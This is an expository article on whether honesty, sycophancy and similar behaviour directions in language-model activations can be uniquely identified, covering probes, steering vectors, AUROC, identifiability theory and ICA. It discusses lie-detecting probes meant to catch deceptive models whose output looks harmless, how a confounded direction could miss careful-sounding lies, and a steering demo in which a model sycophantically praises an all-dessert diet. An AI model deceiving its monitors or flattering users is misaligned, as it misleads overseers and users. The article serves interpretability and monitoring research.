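# Can honesty and other behaviour directions in language models be uniquely identified?

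## Directions in a model's activations and why they may be ambiguous

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many long lists of numbers, called activations. AI safety researchers search these activations for behavioural traits such as honesty, refusal and sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They often look for a direction, which is also a list of numbers. To measure a trait, they calculate how far the activations lie along the direction. To make the trait stronger or weaker, they add the direction to the activations. A direction can do either job well on the examples that produced it, but other directions can do just as well on the same examples. Some of those may track something else, such as the tone of an answer.

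### Activations and layers

The model first splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_(ℓ−1) is what arrives from the layer below and h_ℓ is what goes on to the layer above. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Since every layer adds its output to what came in, each token position carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation, in what follows, is the vector that stands in this stream at a given layer and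 token position. From the activation at the last layer the model works out a probability for every possible next token.

In the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each of the 32 layers has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for directions in these vectors, not a single number that represents honesty, because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also explain that no operation in the residual stream gives the individual axes a special role, so a concept may lie along any combination of them.

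### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts lie along directions came from word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that in an earlier kind of language model the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman", so that one vector seemed to stand for the change from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis carries the idea over to activations in general. On this view an activation is approximately a sum,

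h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a fixed direction for one concept and each α is a number for how strongly that concept is present in the text at hand.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate three of the claims that the word "linear" can cover: that the differences within matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a direction, that a linear function of the activation can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept while leaving other concepts alone. It is not obvious in advance that one direction would satisfy all three.

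The hypothesis also has a strong version, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Some models lay out the days of the week around a circle, which counts against the strong version. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test was not one of the "some". They want every claim to name the model, the place inside it, the concept and the dataset. That seems right, and it matters for honesty in particular, because a direction easily gets called "the honesty direction" even though it came from only one set of prompts.

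Even where the hypothesis holds, it guarantees only that a direction exists. Researchers still have to find that direction using a finite set of texts that distinguishes it from nearby directions.

### Probes, difference in means and steering vectors

Suppose a researcher has collected activations from honest and from dishonest answers. Honesty here has the sense that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, give it: an honest model asserts what it thinks is true, whether or not it is right. (A truthful model, by contrast, avoids asserting falsehoods.)

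The simplest way to get a direction from such a collection is the difference in means, which is the average activation of the honest answers minus that of the dishonest ones. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and two honest answers give (2, 5) and (4, 3) while two dishonest ones give (1, 4) and (−1, 2). The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 3), so the difference is v = (3, 1).

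A linear probe is a classifier that assigns each activation the score w·h + c. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and c is a constant that sets the cut-off. Researchers usually choose the w and c whose scores best predict the labels on a set of labelled examples, but they can also use the difference in means as w. In the small example, v·h is 11 and 15 for the honest answers and 7 and −1 for the dishonest ones, so setting c = −8 gives the honest answers positive scores and the dishonest ones negative scores.

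Researchers use a steering vector v to change a model's behaviour. While the model is writing, they replace the activation h with h + k·v, where k sets the strength and a negative k pushes away from the trait. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early form of the method that took v from a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over many pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector v is the average difference between the two activations at that letter. In one demonstration, a user proposes to eat nothing but dessert. Llama 2 calls this a great idea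 when the sycophancy vector is added and declines to recommend the diet when it is subtracted.

To find an honesty direction, Zou and colleagues instructed a model to be honest in one set of prompts and dishonest in another, then extracted the main direction along which the paired activations differed. They used this direction as a lie detector, scoring the model's answer token by token, and added it to the activations to push the model towards honest statements.

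*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that monitoring a model's output alone is not enough, because a deceptive model may write text that looks harmless. Probes also add little computation, since they use activations the monitored model has already computed, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out for misuse detection. Steering changes behaviour without retraining, through one addition per token, and researchers can turn it up, down or off. Monitoring and steering both depend on having the right direction. If a supposed honesty direction tracked a careful tone instead, a probe would miss lies that sound careful, and steering would make the model sound careful while it lied.

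Steering a model successfully with a direction doesn't show that the direction is unique either. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only one that does so, or capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

### AUROC and cosine similarity

To compare directions one needs a measure of how well each sorts examples, and another of how alike two directions are.

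To measure how well a direction sorts examples, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose an honesty detector scores two honest answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two dishonest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The honest answer scores higher in three of the four possible honest-dishonest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. A value of 0 means every dishonest answer scores above every honest one, so flipping the sign of the detector would make it perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling the length of a direction doesn't change it, though using different examples can change it a lot.

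Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their length:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 1/√2, about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. High dimensions call for some care with the small values. Two directions picked at random among 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine near zero is what one should expect of unrelated directions, and 0.3 is already a good deal of overlap.

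The cosine between two vectors depends on the units of the axes. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns (1, 1) into (1, 10) and lowers its cosine with (1, 0) from 0.71 to about 0.10. Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why the ordinary dot product should be the meaningful one inside a language model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that probe weights and steering vectors respond differently to such a stretch, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

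### Honesty mixed with tone

The ambiguity already appears in a model with only two traits. Let every activation have the form

h = z·a + s·b + noise

Here z is +1 if the answer is honest and −1 if it is dishonest, and s is +1 if the answer hedges and −1 if it is blunt. The vectors a and b are the true directions of honesty and hedging. The noise is everything else that varies between answers; it averages to zero and is unrelated to either trait. This assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds fully for both traits. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the noise be small and equally strong in every direction.

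A model that knows the capital of Australia could answer in four ways when asked to name it. "I believe it's Canberra, but do check" is honest and hedged, and "Canberra" is honest and blunt. Replacing Canberra with Sydney makes each answer dishonest. The table lists the noise-free activation for each of the four answers and its score along three directions.

| Answer | z | s | Activation | Score along a | Score along b | Score along a + b |
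|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hedged | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dishonest, blunt | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Honest, blunt | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dishonest, hedged | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that every honest answer in the researcher's data hedges and every dishonest one is blunt, so that only the first two rows of the table occur. Every honest answer then scores higher than every dishonest one along a, b and a + b, so the AUROC is 1 for each direction. The difference in means is 2(a + b), which mixes honesty and tone equally. Even 2b − a, which is (−1, 2), separates the answers perfectly, giving honest ones a score of 1 and dishonest ones −1. Yet its cosine with the true honesty direction is about −0.45, so it points partly towards dishonesty.

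In these data s always equals z, so the activation is h = z·(a + b) + noise, which depends on a and b only through their sum. The activations would have been the same if honesty had been (0, 1) and hedging (1, 0), or if the model had no direction for hedging and honesty lay along (1, 1). A million more answers of the same two kinds would only give a more precise estimate of 2(a + b). Someone who relabelled the same data "hedged" and "blunt" would get the same vector and call it the tone direction. In statistical terms, a is not identifiable here, which means roughly that the distribution of the data does not determine it.

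Choosing the direction with the highest AUROC makes the problem slightly worse. With more noise, the sorting is no longer perfect, and a + b scores higher than a because it uses two signals instead of one. A researcher following this rule would therefore pick the mixture.

The directions give different results when tested on the missing answers, honest blunt ones against dishonest hedged ones (the last two rows of the table). Along a, the AUROC is still 1. Along b, it is 0, with every answer on the wrong side. Along a + b, both kinds of answer score zero apart from noise, so the AUROC is 0.5. Steering also distinguishes the directions, at least if later layers extract z and s from the activation as the formula defines them. Starting from a dishonest blunt answer, (−1, −1), adding 2a gives an honest blunt answer and adding 2(a + b) gives an honest hedged one. Adding 2b gives a dishonest hedged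 answer, which an evaluator who takes tentative wording as a sign of candour would count as a success.

Two traits seldom correlate so completely in real data, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where they do. When a model answers truthfully because its instructions call for the truth, the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so a label for one is a label for the other. Weaker correlations are common. Park and colleagues imagine a body of French text that is mostly about men, from which a probe for French could also pick up maleness, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that steering vectors can be contaminated in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the same question on both sides of each pair, hoping that the other variables would cancel. This cancels whatever belongs to the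 question, but anything that changes along with the answer stays in the difference. In the example of honesty and tone, tone stays because it changes in every pair.

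## What it means for a direction to be identifiable

In the example of honesty and tone, a researcher could not have told which direction was honesty from honest hedged answers and dishonest blunt ones, however many there were, but a few honest blunt answers would have been enough. Whether a direction is identifiable therefore depends on the kind of data a researcher has and, less obviously, on what the researcher assumes about how activations arise.

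### Observational equivalence

A researcher starts with a model class, the set of all explanations under consideration. In the example, it contains every formula h = z·a + s·b + noise, where a and b can be any vectors. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same probability distribution for everything the researcher observes. All the explanations equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value throughout each equivalence class, apart from differences the researcher has declared harmless, such as a change of length. This follows the textbook definition from mathematical statistics that Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) quote in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*: a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions.

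Identifiability is defined for one quantity at a time. With only the two kinds of answer, a is not identifiable, but the sum a + b is, because it has the same value in every equivalent model. Real models show something similar. An attention head, a part of a layer that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on, generally has no counterpart in another model. Yet Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found that the attention each token receives, summed over heads, was much the same across 67 models. On average, a model's ranking of the tokens by this sum had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models.

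To see why the assumptions matter, suppose the researcher collects only hedged answers, some honest and some dishonest. Their averages are a + b and −a + b, and the difference is 2a, so honesty is identifiable. Now let the model class include an interaction between the traits, a vector c whose sign depends on whether z and s agree:

h = z·a + s·b + z·s·c + noise

The same data now give a difference of 2a + 2c, which isn't enough to separate a from c. The researcher also needs blunt answers, for which the difference is 2a − 2c. Averaging the two differences gives 2a again. The hedged answers alone therefore identify the honesty direction only if the researcher assumes that honesty changes the activations in the same way whatever the tone.

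### Three grades of equivalence class

Researchers usually try to recover a factor only up to some class of changes, and a larger class means a weaker result. To show the usual grades of recovery, the example needs a third factor, t, which is +1 if the question is about medicine and −1 if it is about law. The table shows what a method that turns each activation into three numbers might return at each grade.

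| Recovered up to | Possible output for (z, s, t) | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and permutation | (−2s, 5t, 0.5z) | Order, sign and unit of the factors |
| A subspace | (z + s, z − 2s, 3t) | Which mixture of the first two numbers is honesty |
| Any invertible linear map | (z + t, s − t, z + s + t) | Which mixture of all three is honesty |

At the first grade, each output follows a single factor. The researcher still has to find out which output follows honesty and which sign means honest, but a pair of labelled answers that differ only in honesty is enough to determine both. Nelson and colleagues consider these ambiguities generally unavoidable, since a set of factors has no natural order and most factors have no natural sign. A slightly weaker version also lets each output be a curved function of its factor, such as z³ for a factor that varies continuously.

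At the subspace grade, the method has separated topic from honesty and tone, but not honesty from tone. A researcher can change the activation within the honesty-tone plane without changing the topic. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, by Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives a case where only the subspace can be identified. They studied how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, and showed that in a linear version of the problem, the data determine the subspace in which tasks differ but not the axes within it. In the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3-8B, they then found a subspace of about 70 dimensions that carried much of the task information. Copying only that part of the activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the rest restored none.

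The last grade keeps all the information but mixes it across the numbers. Honesty can still be recovered from the table's third row as twice the first number plus the second minus the third. If the linear map is a pure rotation, it also preserves lengths and angles, and therefore cosine similarities. A general linear map can change all of these.

The original data, which contain two kinds of answer, do not identify the directions even up to an invertible map, because they also fit a model in which hedging has no direction. That model has one direction instead of two, and no invertible map turns two directions into one.

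How much precision a researcher needs depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose minimum grades:

- For detection they ask only for recovery up to a linear map, because a linear probe can undo the scrambling. The probe then needs labels that distinguish honesty from tone, so the labels do the work that the representation left undone.
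- For steering they ask for the subspace that belongs to the concept. The honesty-tone plane would not do for someone who wants to change honesty and leave tone alone. A subspace containing only honesty would, even if honesty turned out to have several dimensions.
- For editing a single stored fact they ask for the individual factors. Interpretation needs the same grade whenever a researcher wants to say what one coordinate means, since at any weaker grade an equally good solution would give that coordinate a different mixture of meanings.

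These are proposals and not theorems. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest grade that suffices for reliable steering as an open question.

### Estimation error, existence and usefulness

A direction can also be uncertain because the dataset is small. For an average over n answers, that error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make it about ten times smaller. More data does not reduce a failure of identifiability, and resampling won't reveal it. A researcher who recomputes the difference in means on random halves of the original data will get nearly the same vector every time, because every half contains the same confounder (a factor that varies together with the trait).

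In an intermediate case, honesty and hedging usually occur together, but not always. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and each is present in half the answers. As the data grow, the difference in means converges to 2a + 1.8b, which still mixes the two directions. But *a* is identifiable if the researcher also labels hedging, because comparing honest and dishonest answers with the same hedging label gives 2a. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which only one of them is present make separation possible in theory.

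Whether a single honesty direction exists is also a separate question from whether the data identify it. In the example, a single honesty direction exists by construction, but the data don't identify it. Conversely, if honesty took up several dimensions, a probe would still return one direction, possibly the same one on every run. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes trained on different datasets may then find different directions, each a valid but incomplete view of the same subspace.

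A direction can be useful without being unique. The mixture a + b will keep separating new honest answers from dishonest ones well as long as honest answers hedge and dishonest ones don't.

### Three things "the honesty direction" can mean

Suppose a researcher tells a model to lie, collects its answers and labels them dishonest. The label records one factor that generated the text, the instruction to lie, but the model might compute its answers from another variable, such as whether a statement fits its assigned role. A training procedure returns a direction, which may change when the training is repeated with a different random seed. People use "the honesty direction" for the factor, the variable and the returned direction, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

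An older result on grammar shows how the first two can differ. Joshi and colleagues recount that a linear probe on BERT, an early language model, identified each word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, the model predicted words almost as well as before. Grammar had shaped the text and was clearly detectable in the activations, but the model seems to have made little use of that information. An honesty probe could also detect information that the model barely uses, and its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this.

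For the third meaning, Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every optimal training run, given unlimited data, produces the same representation up to a stated class of changes. It is *structurally* identifiable if every such run recovers a particular hidden quantity u, up to the same changes. They summarise the difference as being consistent versus being consistently correct. Both definitions allow a small error ε because real networks never match exactly.

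They measured the first property on pairs of separately trained networks. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, they looked for the transformation that best aligned one copy's activations with the other's. The average remaining error, as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space, was 0.219 when they allowed only reordering coordinates and changing their signs, 0.150 with rotations and 0.131 with any linear map. So the copies were more alike in their overall geometry than in their individual coordinates. These comparisons don't test whether either copy had the right concepts.

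In ordinary regression, a result can be consistent without being correct. Nelson and colleagues consider fitting a straight line to data from a curve. As a simple case, suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, the fitted line is y = x − 1/6. Its slope is statistically identifiable, but the curve has no constant slope. If x runs from 1 to 2 instead, the fitted slope is 3. Likewise, the difference in means in the original honesty data is always close to 2(a + b), so it is reproducible, but it is not the honesty direction.

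Structural identifiability is stronger than agreement between runs, because if every run recovers u up to a harmless change, the runs must agree up to such changes. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence against structural identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats agreement as a prerequisite for finding true concepts with sparse autoencoders. But agreement doesn't establish what u is. A researcher can define u as the factor that generated the text, which calls for data in which that factor varies separately from others, or as the variable the model uses, which calls for experiments that change the activations.

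### Should researchers state the equivalence class?

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should name the quantity the researcher wants to know (the estimand), the kinds of intervention the claim covers, and the equivalence class of answers that the evidence leaves open. They also want the claim to match the type of evidence. The claim that activations along v correlate with honesty is about an association, while the claim that adding v makes answers more honest is about the effect of an intervention. The claim that a particular lie would have been a true answer if the activation had been different is a counterfactual, which needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

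In one of their cases, steering, an experimenter adds k·v to the activation and finds that honesty rises with k. This shows that v gives some control over honesty, but not that the model represents honesty along v, since v may combine several concepts, other vectors may work as well, and the effect may depend on a shortcut the model doesn't normally take. They suggest checking whether v still works on other data, whether it leaves other behaviour unchanged, and whether its effects combine with the rest of the computation as they would if v were a variable in it.

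They also reviewed 50 interpretability papers and found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and because the annotators' ratings of their own confidence agreed little better than chance.

One objection comes from researchers who judge interpretability by results. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for picking measurable tasks that would bring a larger goal closer if solved, and judging methods by their performance on those tasks. On this view, if a lie detector catches lies, it hardly matters whether it has found *the* honesty direction. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that hold for the test but not for the real goal, which is again a question of identifiability. The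 reply is sound, but it doesn't show that theory is the best way to rule out those explanations. Testing a detector on many different kinds of lies also rules out alternatives, and Joshi and colleagues accept that broad testing is a partial solution. They have yet to show that their framework predicts failures in advance.

Identifiability theorems also rest on assumptions that are often hard to check. Nelson and colleagues say this about their own main condition, which limits how much a network may stretch or squeeze distances. They also say that nobody can verify the condition of an earlier theorem without already knowing the true factors. If we can't tell whether a theorem's assumptions hold, it may not settle whether a direction is identifiable.

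It is also unclear what the true factors of a language model would be, since no list of its concepts exists. Joshi and colleagues respond by making identifiability depend on the interactions available to the researcher. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and a researcher can tell them apart only with a magnet. Likewise, an experiment can separate two concepts in a model only if it includes a condition under which they behave differently. This approach doesn't need a true list, but the concept it identifies may not be honesty in the everyday sense.

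These objections don't undermine the modest part of the proposal, which is to state what the evidence leaves open. For the original honesty data, one could say that the difference in means identifies, up to scale, the sum of honesty and everything else that differed between the two groups. That one sentence would warn readers that the direction may partly reflect tone.

### Scores for recovery and what they miss

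When the true factors are known, as in synthetic data, researchers can score how well a method recovered them. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. As *CausalVerse* (2025) defines it, one computes the correlation between every true factor and every learned feature, matches each factor with a different feature so that the total is as large as possible, and averages:

MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

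Here d is the number of factors, ẑ is the learned features, and π(i) is the feature matched with factor i. Recovery up to scale and permutation would give an MCC of 1. For the weaker grades, researchers use R², the share of the variation in the true factors that the learned features together explain. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, reports MCC for single factors and R² for subspaces.

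A high MCC can mislead when the factors are correlated. Suppose a method returns the features 2z + s and z + 2s, where z is honesty and s is tone. If the two factors are uncorrelated, each feature has a correlation of 0.89 with its matched factor, so the MCC is 0.89. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the method has not changed. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC for mixed features like these approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

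They found other cases where a method can score high without recovering the factors. Random numbers unrelated to the factors reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many features as examples, because with so many features, some will match by chance. They advise against trusting the score when the number of features exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, that means using over 40,000 examples. MCC also counts only matched pairs, so a method that recovered one factor out of ten and dropped the rest got a perfect score. R² worked well with correlated factors and random features, but it doesn't distinguish separated factors from mixed ones.

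Two further scores look at how features and concepts pair up. One trains a classifier to predict the concepts from the features and notes how important each feature is for each concept. Let pⱼ be the share of a feature's importance that goes to concept j, out of K concepts. The feature's disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_K pⱼ

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if the feature matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. With two concepts, a feature that is 90% about honesty and 10% about tone scores 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept, measuring whether it depends on one feature or many. If ten features each tracked only honesty, their disentanglement would be high but honesty's completeness would be low.

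Mueller and colleagues used these scores on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly two of these concepts were correlated. The MCC of linear probes stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and fell beyond it. The team also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders' features had high disentanglement but low completeness, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

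Features with high disentanglement scores can still affect several concepts when steered. Mueller and colleagues steered the feature best correlated with each concept and divided the effect on that concept by the summed effects on the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. A ratio below 1 means that the side effects together are larger than the intended effect, so even the best average was poor. The disentanglement scores measure which concepts a feature correlates with, but the effect of steering depends on how later layers use the feature.

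All of these scores also depend on the labels. In the original honesty data, every feature has exactly the same correlation with the honesty label as with the tone label.

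## Why unlabelled data cannot separate the factors

In the original data, honesty and hedging always occurred together, so no method could have told them apart. If the two instead vary independently, a researcher with unlimited activations but no labels might be able to find both directions from the shape of the data alone. This depends on how the factors are distributed and how the model combines them.

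### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Let honesty z and hedging s come in degrees, each following a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) independently of the other. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and leaving out the noise, the activation is h = z·a + s·b = (z, s). Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees to get two new ones:

u₁ = (z + s)/√2 and u₂ = (s − z)/√2

An answer with z = 2 and s = 0, for example, has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = −1.41. Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and the covariance of the two is ½ − ½ = 0. Gaussian factors mixed in this way are independent whenever their covariance is zero, so u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard Gaussians. The activation is also a sum of these new factors along new directions:

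h = u₁·(0.71, 0.71) + u₂·(−0.71, 0.71)

In this second explanation, the first direction is an equal mixture of honesty and hedging, but both explanations predict the same data. The density of the activations at a point (h₁, h₂) is (1/2π)·exp(−(h₁² + h₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Directions rotated by any other angle would therefore fit the data as well as those rotated by 45 degrees.

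Statisticians have known about this problem in factor analysis for decades. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains it by counting unknowns and equations. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Activations with 4,096 coordinates have about 8.4 million variances and covariances, but specifying the directions of 4,096 factors takes 16.8 million numbers, so there are more unknowns than equations.

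### Why non-Gaussian factors are different

Now let z and s again be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations lie at the four corners of a square. After the 45-degree rotation, the pair (u₁, u₂) takes the values (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The new factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because u₂ must be 0 whenever u₁ is 1.41. A researcher who assumes independent factors can therefore reject the rotated factors. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the factors independent, and these just swap the factors or flip their signs.

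Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. A mixture of independent factors is usually closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the factors themselves. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for z and −1 for u₁. An ICA algorithm first rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance, then searches for the directions that look least Gaussian. If the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible, these directions are unique up to order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof back to the 1950s.

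If the data contain all four kinds of answer, a researcher could find the two directions without labels, but could not tell which one is honesty.

### What changes when the mixing is nonlinear

ICA needs the activation to be a weighted sum of the factors. If the activation can be any invertible function of the factors, assuming they are independent does little to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist when this mixing function is unrestricted.

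*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) restates the result that for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, some function of both is independent of x₁. For two coordinates of an activation, one such function is the second coordinate's percentile among all activations that have the same first coordinate. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever the first coordinate is, so it is independent of the first coordinate, and together they determine the original pair. If independence were the only test, the first coordinate would absurdly count as a true factor, and so would any other coordinate.

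*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows only one factor. If two or more independent factors vary continuously, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

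The proof builds the new factors in three steps. It transforms the old factors into Gaussians, rotates them, which can be done without changing their joint distribution, and then reverses the transformation. Suppose honesty and hedging are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The table shows these steps for two texts that differ only in honesty.

| Step | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
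| Start with honesty and hedging | (9, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Replace each factor with the share of texts below it, which is uniform between 0 and 1 | (0.90, 0.60) | (0.50, 0.60) |
| Replace each share with the point on a standard Gaussian that has this share below it | (1.28, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (1.09, −0.73) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| Turn the Gaussian values back into shares | (0.86, 0.23) | (0.57, 0.57) |
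| Turn the shares back into the original scale | (8.6, 2.3) | (5.7, 5.7) |

Changing only honesty between the texts changed both new factors. Across all texts, the new factors are still independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, because the rotation leaves the joint distribution of the Gaussians unchanged and the last two steps undo the first two.

If a model computes its activations as some function F of honesty and hedging, the same activations can also be computed from the new factors, by reversing the steps in the table and then applying F. Both descriptions produce the same data, so an unsupervised method has to return the same answer under both. That answer must therefore mix the factors of at least one description.

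### Do the theorem's premises hold for language models?

Locatello and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, that the mixing function can be anything, and that the researcher sees only the observations. Some of these assumptions fit language models much better than others.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because honest answers about medicine probably hedge more than honest answers about capital cities. But dropping it makes the directions harder to identify. If any dependence between the factors is allowed, the data don't determine the directions even when the mixing is linear, because z·a + s·b equals (z + s)·a + s·(b − a), which replaces the honesty factor z with z + s. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for dependent factors.

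The theorem also requires factors that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover traits that are simply present or absent, which are ambiguous in a different way. If honesty (z) and hedging (s) are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, then their product z·s, which is +1 when both traits are present or both are absent, is also independent of z. A researcher who allows any mixing function can't tell whether four clusters of activations come from honesty and hedging or from honesty and the product.

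The premise that the mixing can be anything conflicts with the linear representation hypothesis. If all concepts were directions, and were independent, non-Gaussian and no more numerous than the coordinates, linear ICA would find them. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied linear ICA to a million activations from each layer of three small models. The directions it found were much less Gaussian than random ones, and many made sense to human annotators. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that independent factors produced the data, because ICA returns the least Gaussian directions available whether or not they did. Fitting was also difficult. On GPT-2 Small, a standard version of the algorithm met its stopping criterion in only 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling the activations and accepting fits in which a few directions had not converged raised this to 10.

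The third premise is the least realistic, because language-model researchers choose the prompts, read the text and can change the activations. Extra observations alone can make nonlinear factors identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs of this for data that form a suitable time series, and for cases where the researcher also observes another variable that shifts the factors' distributions. The theorem therefore applies to someone who runs an algorithm on activations alone and expects honesty to be one of the factors it returns. It doesn't rule out finding an honesty direction with more information.

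### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments on pictures whose true factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, were known. They compared six methods on seven datasets. The methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstructs the picture from them. Each method adds a different constraint or penalty meant to make each number follow a single factor. The team trained each method on each dataset with six strengths of its constraint or penalty and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 networks.

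How well a network separated the factors depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, so a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to disentanglement, so a researcher could not use them to recognise the good runs. The team also tried reusing the setting that had scored best in one test. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure of disentanglement, this setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

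These failures occurred in small image networks from 2019 and don't carry over directly to language models, but they show that the ambiguity also arises outside contrived mathematical examples. They may be partly due to the fact that such networks usually assume Gaussian factors, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, brings back the rotation problem.

In later work on the same seven datasets, labels for just 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and pick out disentangled networks (summarised in Locatello, 2021, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*). For a dataset of 100,000 pictures, that is 10 to 500 labels.

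### Can built-in biases pick out the right factors?

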